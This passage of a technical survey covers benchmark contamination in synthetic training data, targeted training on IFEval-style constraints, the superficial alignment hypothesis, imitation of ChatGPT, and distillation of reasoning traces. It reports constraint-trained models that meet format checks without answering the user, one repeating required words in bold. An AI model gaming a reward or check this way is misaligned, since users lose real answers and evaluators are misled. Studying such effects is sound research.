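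Yang, Chiang and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to find the closest training examples, then had GPT-4 decide whether each pair was the same question. This was much more reliable on paraphrases and translations, but it misses any match that the embedding search doesn't retrieve.

With this method, they found rewordings of 21 of the 164 HumanEval problems in Code Alpaca, the source of WizardCoder's seeds, and rewordings of 13 in a public Evol-Instruct coding set. The overlap may have inflated HumanEval scores for models trained on either set. But it probably doesn't explain why evolved data beat the seeds in WizardCoder's experiment, since the seeds seem to have had at least as much overlap.

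A low contamination figure is only as reliable as the check that produced it. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that at most 0.057 percent of the documents in any of its synthetic datasets share ten consecutive words with a test item, and calls this negligible. But a language model wrote these documents by rephrasing web pages, so they could easily contain reworded test questions that the check would miss. The figure is also a percentage of training documents, not of test questions, and it corresponds to 5,991 documents, enough to cover every question in a small benchmark.

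Some recent projects combine several checks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

### When a teacher model supplies the test items

A builder can contaminate a synthetic dataset without looking at the test. If the teacher model trained on test questions, it may reproduce them in the data it writes, which *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) calls indirect contamination. Builders rarely know what a teacher trained on, so they have to search its output for test questions.

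Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of the Olmo 3 post-training data and 1 percent of its pretraining data for semantic duplicates. These are training examples that would teach a model to solve a particular test item even if the wording is different. They found at least one for every problem in the coding test MBPP and for 76 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. None of the published filters they tried removed more than 6.5 percent of these duplicates. They also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle test, in the reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

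The duplicates don't prove that a teacher copied the tests. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Many programmers have written that function, so a large collection of Python code would contain it anyway.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of such duplicates using MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. They wrote new versions of half its questions and tuned Olmo 3 on them, with worked solutions from Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88, both on the questions they had rewritten and on the other half. In a more realistic experiment, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary tuning examples with rewritten MuSR questions. After ten passes over the data, three base models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half that had not been rewritten than the same models tuned on ordinary examples alone.

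Holding out individual questions therefore doesn't rule out this kind of gain. But the gain on the other half looks more like practice than memorization, since the models had not trained on versions of those questions. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that duplication matters more than similarity, because tuning on the existing texts closest to MuSR hardly helped. However, none of those texts contained a MuSR-like problem. Tuning on new MuSR-style stories that don't match any test question would have been a better comparison.

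It is also unclear how far such gains extend to other tests. Olmo 3's scores on a related detective-story test stayed flat, but they were close to chance from the start. Tuning on MBPP duplicates also raised the score on HumanEval, another coding test, from 55.3 to 67.0, so some of what the model learned carried over.

### Giving every model the same practice

Legitimate practice can also make a comparison misleading if one model has had more of it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, propose giving every model the same practice before testing. They compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, around when developers started to report adding instruction data to pretraining. They fitted this equation to the scores:

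accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + error

C is pretraining compute, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

They then tuned every model on the same practice data and fitted the equation again. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. As a check, they also created a similar lead on purpose by giving practice to some copies of the older models and not to others:

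| Comparison | Lead on MMLU, points | Lead on GSM8K, points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over those without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further practice for both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The lead almost disappears in both cases, which suggests that the newer models were ahead mainly because they had more training on this kind of task. On MMLU, much of that training seems to have been with the multiple-choice format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed the lettered options and compared the probabilities of the answers, the newer models' lead fell below one point. On two other tests, older and newer models were about equal until the researchers added lettered options, which created a gap of 11 to 12 points. Memorized questions would not explain this pattern well.

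These models are now old. The result compares models at equal computation, so it doesn't mean that progress stopped in 2023. Unlike the original score, the adjusted score measures what a model can do after practice, but people who use the model as released need to know what it can do without any.

According to a follow-up, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), tuning one base model on different reasoning datasets as practice can give very different scores. The paper proposes a form of reinforcement learning that needs no practice set.

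Dataset builders can use the same idea to compare two datasets. They can tune one copy of a base model on each dataset, test both models, give both the same practice on the target task, and test them again. If one model leads on the first test but not on the second, its dataset may have contributed little beyond practice.

### IFEval and constraints it doesn't contain

IFEval's 25 types of constraint are especially easy to target because a dataset builder can add them to any number of prompts, as the Tülu 3 team did.

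To test whether such training generalizes, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built IFBench from 58 new types of constraint. One requires two statements for every question in the reply. They attached the constraints to unreleased user prompts, making 300 test items. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model further, using reinforcement learning on the 25 IFEval types and 29 others that appear in neither test:

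| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After instruction tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 65.9 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 68.7 |
| Final released model | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 68.2 |
| DPO model with the new training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 66.4 |

The released model scored 53.5 points lower on IFBench than on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models strongly overfit IFEval, but the gap alone can't show how much the model overfit, because they chose IFBench's constraints to be difficult. Even GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50 on IFBench.

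Their training experiments are better evidence. They started with the 29 other types and gradually added the IFEval types to the training data, which raised the IFEval score but had less effect on IFBench. They also varied the numbers in the constraints. For example, a model might train on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and be tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on different numbers from the test always did worse than models trained on the same ones, so part of what they learned was tied to particular numbers. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked at least as well as training on the same range.

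But targeted training can also generalize. The new training raised the DPO model's score by 11.1 points on IFEval and 19.1 points on IFBench, even though none of IFBench's constraint types were in the training data. Training on varied constraints seems to help with this generalization.

But the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell by 12.2 points, and some replies met the constraints without answering the question. In one published example, the user asks for the best price for flowers and requires certain words in the reply, and the model just repeats those words in bold. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward for generally good answers, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell back to 30.

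IFBench is a narrow test. *LIFT* (2026) classes IFBench's constraints as global, meaning they apply to the whole reply, but a user may want a rule to apply to only one paragraph.

A builder can also borrow a test's categories without using its questions. Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*, took their constraint categories from one benchmark, CFBench, and their ways of combining constraints from another, ComplexBench. They built about 13,000 examples and evaluated the tuned models on those two benchmarks, IFEval and four similar tests. They also used IFBench to check performance on new constraints. The table shows the change in score, in points:

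| Model and training | Average of the seven tests | IFBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instruction tuning | +9.1 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, reinforcement learning | +11.7 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction tuning | −0.2 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reinforcement learning | +0.9 | +1.3 |
| Ministral 8B, instruction tuning | −8.7 | −5.0 |
| Ministral 8B, reinforcement learning | +0.1 | +5.8 |

For the smallest model, instruction tuning produced a large gain on the seven tests and almost none on IFBench. On IFEval alone, its score rose from 45.3 to 65.6. The model may have mostly learned the kinds of constraint in the seven tests, though IFBench's difficulty could also explain the small gain there.

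Qin and colleagues say that their reinforcement learning method does not overfit IFEval. The Ministral result partly supports this. Its IFEval score rose by 13.1 points and its IFBench score also rose, by 5.8, though drops on other tests kept the seven-test average flat. The gains for the Qwen models are weaker evidence, because the standard error on 300 prompts is about 2 points. The reinforcement learning runs also included maths problems, so the constraint data may not account for all of the gains. In one comparison on the seven tests, training the 7B model on maths alone raised its average by 3.8 points, while training on the constraint data alone lowered it by 3.5.

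### What a targeted gain supports

Matching the data to a task is a sensible way to improve performance on it. A company that needs replies in a fixed format should train on that format, and with RDS+, a few sample questions can be enough to find useful data. Targeting also doesn't require near-copies of the test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selects web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, and even the top-ranked documents have a similarity of only about 0.5.

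Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this kind of practice to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Altitude training gave runners an advantage, but the organizers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a similar argument that a language model trained on every common task may be useful even if it generalizes poorly to unfamiliar ones.

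People usually read a benchmark score as evidence of something broader. Users care about MMLU because it is supposed to measure knowledge, but few of them ask multiple-choice questions, so a gain that comes from practising the format is of little value to them. Users do set word limits, however, so a model that learns to follow them has improved in a useful way.

When training data is built to resemble a benchmark, a gain on that benchmark supports a claim only about the task the model practised. A higher IFEval score after training on IFEval's constraints is evidence that the model follows those constraints better, but other tests are needed to show that it follows instructions better in general. The same applies to question-answering data made to resemble Natural Questions. When researchers build both the data and the test, as with WizardLM's own test set, the data can resemble the test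 even if nobody copied a question.

A builder who wants to make a broader claim can take three precautions:

1. **Hold out whole task types.** Before creating the data, choose some kinds of constraint or problem to leave out, and test on those. Holding out questions alone would have missed the MuSR effect.
2. **Use tests published after the data.** The test should also be newer than the base model and the teacher, since either could have trained on an older one. *SHELF* (2026) cites GSM1k, a fresh test built to match GSM8K, on which accuracy dropped by up to eight points. A new test prevents direct copying but not practice on the same kind of task. A private test can help too. In the quantum field theory study, training raised the score on a private test by 5.7 points and on two sets adapted from public material by 5.6 and 5.9, so contamination probably doesn't explain the gains.
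3. **Report targeted and untargeted tests separately.** Spiesberger and colleagues recommend pairing each targeted test with a related one on which the model already scores well above chance. A single average can hide the difference. The new training for Tülu 3 raised IFEval by 11.1 points and lowered AlpacaEval 2 by 12.2, so the average of the two barely changed.

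## Testing whether the model gained skill or copied a manner

A model tuned on ChatGPT's answers soon sounds like ChatGPT. Its answers look better to users and judge models, but it may not solve any more problems than before. Tests with known answers can show whether it does, as long as the scoring doesn't depend on how the model presents its answers.

### Imitating ChatGPT

The best-known experiment is in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023). They tuned GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion on up to 150 million tokens of broad imitation data. The data included about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, ChatGPT's answers from a research dataset comparing them with people's, and 10,000 exchanges from public Discord servers. About 70 crowd workers compared the tuned models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's,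 without knowing which model had written which. They rated around 70 percent of the tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

On MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions, however, the imitation models did no better than the base models they came from, and sometimes did worse. More imitation data didn't help, while a larger base model did. The results for Natural Questions include a second, targeted dataset:

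| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT data | 10 | 15 |
| Data made for this task | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues made the targeted data by giving ChatGPT ten question-answer pairs from the benchmark's validation set and prompting it to generate about 6,000 similar pairs, with answers only a few words long.

They also measured how closely the models trained on broad data copied ChatGPT's manner:

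| Measure | Before tuning | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | ChatGPT, second answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

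The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, so its scores are roughly the best an imitator could get. By 150 million tokens, the imitation model's answers were nearly as close to ChatGPT's in manner as a second ChatGPT answer was. In one published example, both models explain the difference between two learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation is mostly right and the imitation model's is entirely wrong. Crowd workers who don't know the subject could easily miss the errors.

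The fall from 17 to 10 is weaker evidence of lost knowledge than it looks, because a correct but wordy answer loses marks, as on the SQuAD reading test. A model that replies "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma" scores zero if the reference is "Dodoma". Even if a model's knowledge stayed the same, learning to chat would lower its score and learning to answer in a few words would raise it. This could explain part of the fall to 10 and part of the rise to 22. Answer format is a less likely explanation for the lack of improvement on MMLU, where the model only has to choose an option.

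Gudibande and colleagues conclude that developers should improve their base models instead of imitating stronger ones. But their only task-specific experiment used short factual questions, so they did not test whether imitation can teach a task like mathematics when the answers show the working. They trained only on ChatGPT's finished answers and did not try using ChatGPT to guide reinforcement learning. They also left open whether collecting data more carefully, or mixing pretraining text into the tuning data, would have prevented the losses. The base models differed mainly in size, and all are now very old.

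### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In the LIMA paper, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which would explain these results. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format and manner to use with people. Gudibande and colleagues take a similar view and warn that training on facts the base model doesn't know may teach it to guess.

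If the hypothesis is right, tuning should change mostly stylistic words, and a good prompt should work almost as well. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested both predictions in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. For the first, they had a tuned model answer 1,000 prompts. At each position in each answer, they gave the untuned version the text up to that point and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token.

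With Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the tuned model's token was the untuned model's top-ranked token 77.7 percent of the time and among its top three 92.2 percent of the time. The remaining tokens were often words that organize or soften an answer, such as "However", "Here" and "cannot". If a tuned model replied "Great question! The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma", we would expect "Great" to be among these remaining tokens, but not "Dodoma" if the untuned model had already learned the fact.

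The two models can agree on most tokens and still differ in ability. The untuned model always continues from the tuned model's words, so it never has to choose an approach on its own. Some tokens also matter more than others. In a 200-token solution to a maths problem, 7.8 percent is about 16 tokens, and one of them could be the digit that makes the answer right or wrong.

To test the second prediction, Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens, called URIAL. It contains general rules for an assistant and three example questions answered in a friendly, well-organized style. They used GPT-4 and ChatGPT to grade the results from 1 to 5. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with the prompt, compared with 4.44 for its official instruction-tuned version. For Llama 2 7B, the tuned version scored higher, 4.47 to 4.33. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that tuning may still be necessary for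 coding, mathematics and agents.

The URIAL prompt did less well on MT-Bench. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested nine base models with URIAL, and each had a lower average score than its official tuned version. The gap was small for Llama 2 70B (7.11 with URIAL, 7.20 tuned) but large for the newer Llama 3 70B (6.40 with URIAL, 8.74 tuned). Most of the Llama 3 gap came from the second turn of the conversation, where the base model with URIAL scored 5.09 and the tuned model scored 8.51.

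These official models had received much more training than a small instruction dataset provides. URIAL's examples also contain only one turn each. When Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. They also tuned models on the same examples they used in prompts. With good examples, prompting and tuning produced nearly equal first-turn scores, but tuning was clearly better on the second turn.

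Part of URIAL's apparent success came from its text-generation settings, which always pick the most likely token and penalize repetition. With these settings and no examples, the untuned Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.52 on the first turn, compared to 6.99 with URIAL. The example answers seem to matter largely for their style. Replacing them with answers to other questions of the same type lowered the score to 6.24, while using answers to unrelated types of question lowered it to 4.13.

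All these scores come from judge models, which reward style. The scores show that a prompt can supply much of an assistant's manner, but they can't show whether tuning adds skill.

### More examples of one task

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with known answers instead. They tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on between 100 and 10,000 examples of a single task, such as maths or coding. The scores roughly followed a power law,

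accuracy ∝ (number of examples)^(1/b)

where b depends on the model and the task. If b is 4, ten times as many examples multiplies accuracy by 10^(1/4), or 1.78, so a score of 20 percent rises to 36. The law must fail eventually because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, but scores on most tasks kept improving well beyond the first hundred examples.

GPT-4o sorted the errors that Llama 3 models made on GSM8K. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 training examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full 7,500. Manner and skill therefore seem to improve at different rates.

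Raghavendra and colleagues also tuned Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA pairs and, separately, on 1,000 GSM8K problems with worked answers. GPT-4o then compared the two models' answers to GSM8K's test questions:

| Training data | Correct answers | Preferred by GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIMA pairs | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| GSM8K problems | 46.5% | 0.24% |

The judge almost always preferred the model that was wrong more often. But on questions that require combining two facts, GPT-4o preferred the task-specific model, which was also more accurate.

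The maths result still doesn't prove that tuning taught a new skill. The model practised on GSM8K's own training problems, so it learned the kind of solution the test requires. Scores followed a similar trend on GSM1k, so memorized test questions are an unlikely explanation. But the base model may already have been able to do much of this arithmetic with a better prompt.

The claim that tuning can't add knowledge is easier to refute. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that happened after the model's training data ended and tuned the model on a direct question about each. They then tested it on questions that combined the event with another fact. For one question, the model had to name the father of the artist with Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. Accuracy rose from 12 to 37 percent. Some of that gain could come from learning the answer format, but a model that had already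 been trained on such questions also improved, from 27 to 55 percent.

### Changing only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of the change from tuning is superficial. A language model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h. Its last layer, W, then converts h into a score for every possible next token. They kept the rest of an untuned Llama 2 model fixed and trained only an adjustment to the last layer:

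token scores = (W + ΔW) × h

The researchers trained ΔW, an adjustment to the model's last layer, to reproduce the token probabilities of Llama 2 Chat. They reason that adjusting the last layer can change which words the model prefers but not how it relates different parts of the text, so they count whatever ΔW can reproduce as superficial.

On GSM8K, the 7B model scored 3.7 percent before the adjustment and 14.0 after it, while the chat version scored 23.0. The adjustment therefore recovered

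(14.0 − 3.7) / (23.0 − 3.7) = 53 percent of the gain

and 62 percent for the 13B model. On two tests of toxic and harmful answers, it recovered the whole improvement.

One example shows why it is hard to separate manner from skill. The problem asks for the total cost of three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The untuned model adds the three prices and gets $203. With the adjusted last layer, it begins "To find the total cost" and correctly works out $204, $160 and $330, but adds them incorrectly and gets $894. Llama 2 Chat gets the right total, $694.

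Chen, Perin and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the lack of a deeper ability that the last layer can't supply. But the new opening had already led the model to multiply each price by the number of dozens. A change that looks stylistic can improve the calculation because what the model writes next depends on what it has already written.

### Defining superficiality by program length

Researchers had so far argued about the hypothesis using prompts, small datasets and small changes to a model's weights, with no common scale. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) proposed one in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define

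C(task at score δ, given a model) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ when it can use the model

Here is an invented example with a test of school maths and one untuned model:

| Program | Size | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes on the bare question | 100 bytes | 20% |
| Adds a prompt with a worked example | 500 bytes | 60% |
| Adds a small set of trained weights | 150 kilobytes | 75% |

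A byte is eight bits, so the complexity of scoring 60 percent with this model is at most 4,000 bits, and the complexity of scoring 75 percent is at most 1.2 million bits. These are upper limits because someone might find a shorter program, and no general method can find the shortest. Without the model, a program would have to include everything needed to read English and solve the problems. The hypothesis is that a short program can score high on many such complex tasks once it has access to a pretrained model.

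Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for three kinds of short program. Some contain a prompt, some contain training examples and tune the model on them before answering, and others contain a small set of extra weights. The researchers compressed the examples using the model's predictions, so text the model predicted well took up little space. They didn't count standard software libraries or the computation needed to find a program.

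The untuned models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 percent. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4 percent, and much larger programs did hardly any better.

This definition resolves part of the disagreement between Zhou and colleagues and Raghavendra and colleagues, because both findings can be true of the same task. A little information can take a model most of the way to a high score, while the last few points may require much more. The definition also lets us compare prompts, examples and weights on one scale. By that measure, adjusting only the last layer is inefficient, since it takes a lot of information and still gives lower accuracy than other methods.

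Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately set no limit on how short a program must be to count as superficial. The definition also doesn't separate manner from skill, because an instruction to work step by step takes only a few bytes but can change which problems a model solves.

Full post-training can also raise scores more than the programs found. The best program for the pretrained SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, scored 58.4 percent on GSM8K, while the post-trained version scored 82.8 percent. A program containing all the post-trained weights would match that score, but it would be gigabytes in size. Since the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, part of the difference may again come from practice.

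### Training on worked reasoning

The strongest evidence that the gains aren't purely stylistic comes from training on worked reasoning. An early example is Microsoft's Orca (2023), a LLaMA 13B model tuned on millions of answers in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 explained their reasoning. Its developers reported that it scored more than twice as high as Vicuna on the reasoning test BBH, about level with ChatGPT. BBH questions have known answers, so a friendly tone can't produce that result. But Orca also had far more training data than Vicuna, much of it from research tasks closer to such tests, so the explanations may not have been the main cause.

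Results became much stronger in 2025, when developers could copy long reasoning traces from models such as DeepSeek-R1. These traces include attempted approaches, checks and corrections before the final answer. DeepSeek tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples and released these models as the R1-Distill series.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how few traces would be enough. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in maths, and used Google's Gemini Flash Thinking to write a trace and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples, along with questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already answer. They then sampled 1,000 of the remaining examples across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors.

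| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 chosen only for variety | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 selected (s1K) | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |
| About 800,000 (R1-Distill 32B) | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

AIME 2024 has 30 competition maths problems, MATH500 has 500 easier ones, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions. Training on any 1,000 traces produced 6.6 of the 9.0 points gained on MATH500. Careful selection mattered more on AIME, where it added four problems, though that is a small number for comparing selection methods. The model trained on all 59,000 examples solved one more AIME problem than the model trained on the selected 1,000. The 95 percent interval for that difference runs from −13 to +20 points, so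 the result doesn't show that the two sets are equally good.

R1-Distill did much better on AIME. It had about 800 times as many examples and a stronger teacher, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the extra data contributed.

Muennighoff and colleagues argue that the model learned to reason in pretraining and that tuning just activates this ability. The traces give some support for this, since only 53.6 percent of those selected reach the right answer. The model therefore can't be learning mainly from correct solutions. It may instead be learning to keep working, try alternatives and check its results.

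They also made the model think for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to finish. In one comparison, adding it twice let the model solve one more AIME problem and left its MATH500 score unchanged. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, finds that the apparent benefit of longer thinking in such experiments comes mostly from the lower scores in runs where researchers cut the reasoning short.

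Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *LIMO* with 817 maths problems. They started with tens of millions and kept those that even strong reasoning models often failed. Their model scored 57.1 percent on AIME and 94.8 on MATH, compared with 6.5 and 59.2 for an earlier model trained on about 100 times as much data. They conclude that a few good demonstrations are enough if the model already has the necessary knowledge and room to reason at length. But the two training sets contained different problems and solutions, so the small size of the dataset can't have caused the improvement. Both LIMO and s1 also drew on past AIME exams, which gave their models practice for that test.

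### OpenThoughts and the effect of quantity

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on reasoning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They changed one step of the recipe at a time, usually made 31,600 examples with each version, and compared the tuned models on eight tests. They saved four other tests until the recipe was finished. The final dataset has 1.2 million examples, and the model tuned on it is OpenThinker3-7B:

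| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | R1-Distill 7B | OpenThinker3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 51.3 | 69.0 |
| AIME 2025 (saved) | 8.0 | 38.0 | 53.3 |
| HMMT 2025, competition maths (saved) | 2.0 | 25.0 | 42.7 |
| Newer LiveCodeBench problems (saved) | 16.3 | 34.5 | 51.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice (saved) | 12.7 | 12.4 | 10.2 |

These gains are far too large to come from a change in tone. The AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 problems are also newer than the Qwen2.5 models, so the starting model couldn't have memorized them. Scores did not rise on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. This would make sense if the tuning taught the model to work through problems but added few facts, although all three scores are too low to conclude much from them.

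Some experiments with different recipes fit the idea that tuning draws out an existing ability. None of the methods for removing wrong answers helped significantly, and s1 also worked with many wrong answers in its training data. Questions from one or two good sources worked better than a mixture of eight or sixteen. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 even though it had lower test scores, so the student wasn't simply acquiring the ability of the strongest teacher.

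However, the amount of data mattered a lot. Sampling up to 16 answers to the same question gave large gains without adding new questions. If a few examples were enough to unlock everything useful, we would expect the gains to level off much earlier.

### How the base model changes the answer

Developers tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on Bespoke-Stratos, a set of 17,000 reasoning traces. Muennighoff and colleagues report that the 32B model went from 26.7 to 63.3 percent on AIME 2024. Guha and colleagues report that the 7B model scored 14.3 percent, about the same as its 15.0 percent before tuning. The two groups tested the models differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference in improvement.

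The larger model may already have had most of the skills it needed, while the smaller one had to learn them. The 7B model's AIME 2024 score rose with later OpenThoughts datasets, from 29.3 with 114,000 examples to 60.7 with about a million and 69.0 with 1.2 million. The last score is higher than the 32B model's after training on 17,000 examples. Besides being larger, the later datasets had different questions and, in the last case, a different teacher. Still, the traces seem to have taught the 7B model more than how to format its answers.

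Raghavendra and colleagues found a similar pattern on simpler tasks. Better base models performed better at every amount of tuning data, and larger ones improved more with additional examples. A result like LIMO's may therefore not carry over to a smaller model, or to a subject that pretraining covered poorly.

The origin of a skill is also getting harder to identify. Olmo 3's pretraining data included reasoning traces, so a few tuning examples could reactivate behaviour the model had learned from those traces. The Qwen models' pretraining data isn't public, so outside researchers can't check how many similar traces it contains. Saying that a model learned a skill in pretraining may therefore mean only that it trained on the same kind of data earlier.

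Recent methods also let the student practise instead of just copying finished solutions. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solution and the teacher supplies the probabilities it would give to each token. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds a step for wrong solutions, in which the teacher lists the errors and the student rewrites its work from the last error onward. With Qwen3 1.7B as the student, this raised the average on six maths tests from 50.1 to 54.7 over three training runs. When the student received only the correct answer, the average was 5.9 points lower than with the critique, and also lower than with ordinary on-policy distillation. The paper suggests that students given only the answer learn to state it without learning the reasoning behind it.

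### Is the gain just longer reasoning?

A model tuned on reasoning traces writes much more before it answers, which gives it more computation for each problem, so the tuning might have taught it only to write at length. Several 2026 studies try to separate the effect of the reasoning's length from the effect of its content.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares solutions that follow the same plan but use different numbers of words. Without this control, longer solutions by Qwen3 4B were less often correct, with a correlation of −0.25, because the model wrote more on problems it found hard. Among solutions with the same plan, accuracy on MATH500 differed by only about half a percentage point between longer and shorter solutions for the independently trained reasoning models. Greater length helped some models without reasoning training, but only on the easier GSM8K.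 For DeepSeek's models, the successful longer solutions more often included checks of the result, and these checks helped rather than the extra words.

The effect also depends on how often the model solves the question. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares each solution's length with the typical length of correct solutions to the same question. Length hardly mattered on questions the model almost always or almost never got right. On questions it sometimes solved, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was about as long as a typical correct solution or slightly shorter.

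Very long reasoning can be a sign that a model is stuck. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), R1-Distill 7B got 91.1 percent of MATH500 answers right in its best length group but 24.4 percent in the longest tenth. Qwen3-30B-Thinking still got 84.4 percent right in its longest tenth, a few points below its best. Harder problems probably explain some of R1-Distill's drop, but the contrast shows that the same length can mean different things for different models.

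The length of a model's reasoning can also matter only if the model reasons at all. *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026) separates how often a model reasons from how long it reasons by dividing the average length by the share of answers that contain any reasoning. If half the answers contain 1,000 tokens of reasoning and the rest contain none, the overall average is 500, but the average when the model reasons is 1,000. In the paper's experiments, models that stopped reasoning also tended to lose ability. But one Olmo 3 model always reasoned, and its summarization score rose from 89.0 to 92.4 while its average reasoning shrank from 1,923 tokens to 1,137. The researchers were blending the weights of two models, so the shorter reasoning may not have caused the improvement.

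These studies suggest that a model benefits more from learning when to calculate, check and try another approach than from learning to write answers of a certain length. But they mostly measure answers from fully trained models, so a dataset builder still needs to compare student models tuned on long and shortened versions of the same solutions.

### Observations that would separate skill from manner

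Other comparisons can show what a new dataset taught. Each of these needs a test with known answers:

| Experiment | If the model learned a manner | If it gained a skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt the original model with a few examples in the required format | It catches up | It stays behind |
| Mark the answers by content, ignoring wording and length | The gain disappears | The gain remains |
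| Rewrite the original model's own answers in the teacher's style, then tune a second copy on them | The second copy does as well | The second copy does worse |
| Tune on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples | The score soon levels off | The score keeps rising |
| Test on new problems that need the same method in a different format | Little or no gain | A clear gain |

No single row is decisive. For example, if the original model catches up when given a prompt, then tuning added little that the model didn't already have. But the ability may still be a real skill rather than a style, with the prompt drawing it out, as the bakery problem suggests.

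To distinguish a new skill from one that the original model rarely used, a builder can sample many answers to each problem. If the original model has a probability p of solving a problem, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

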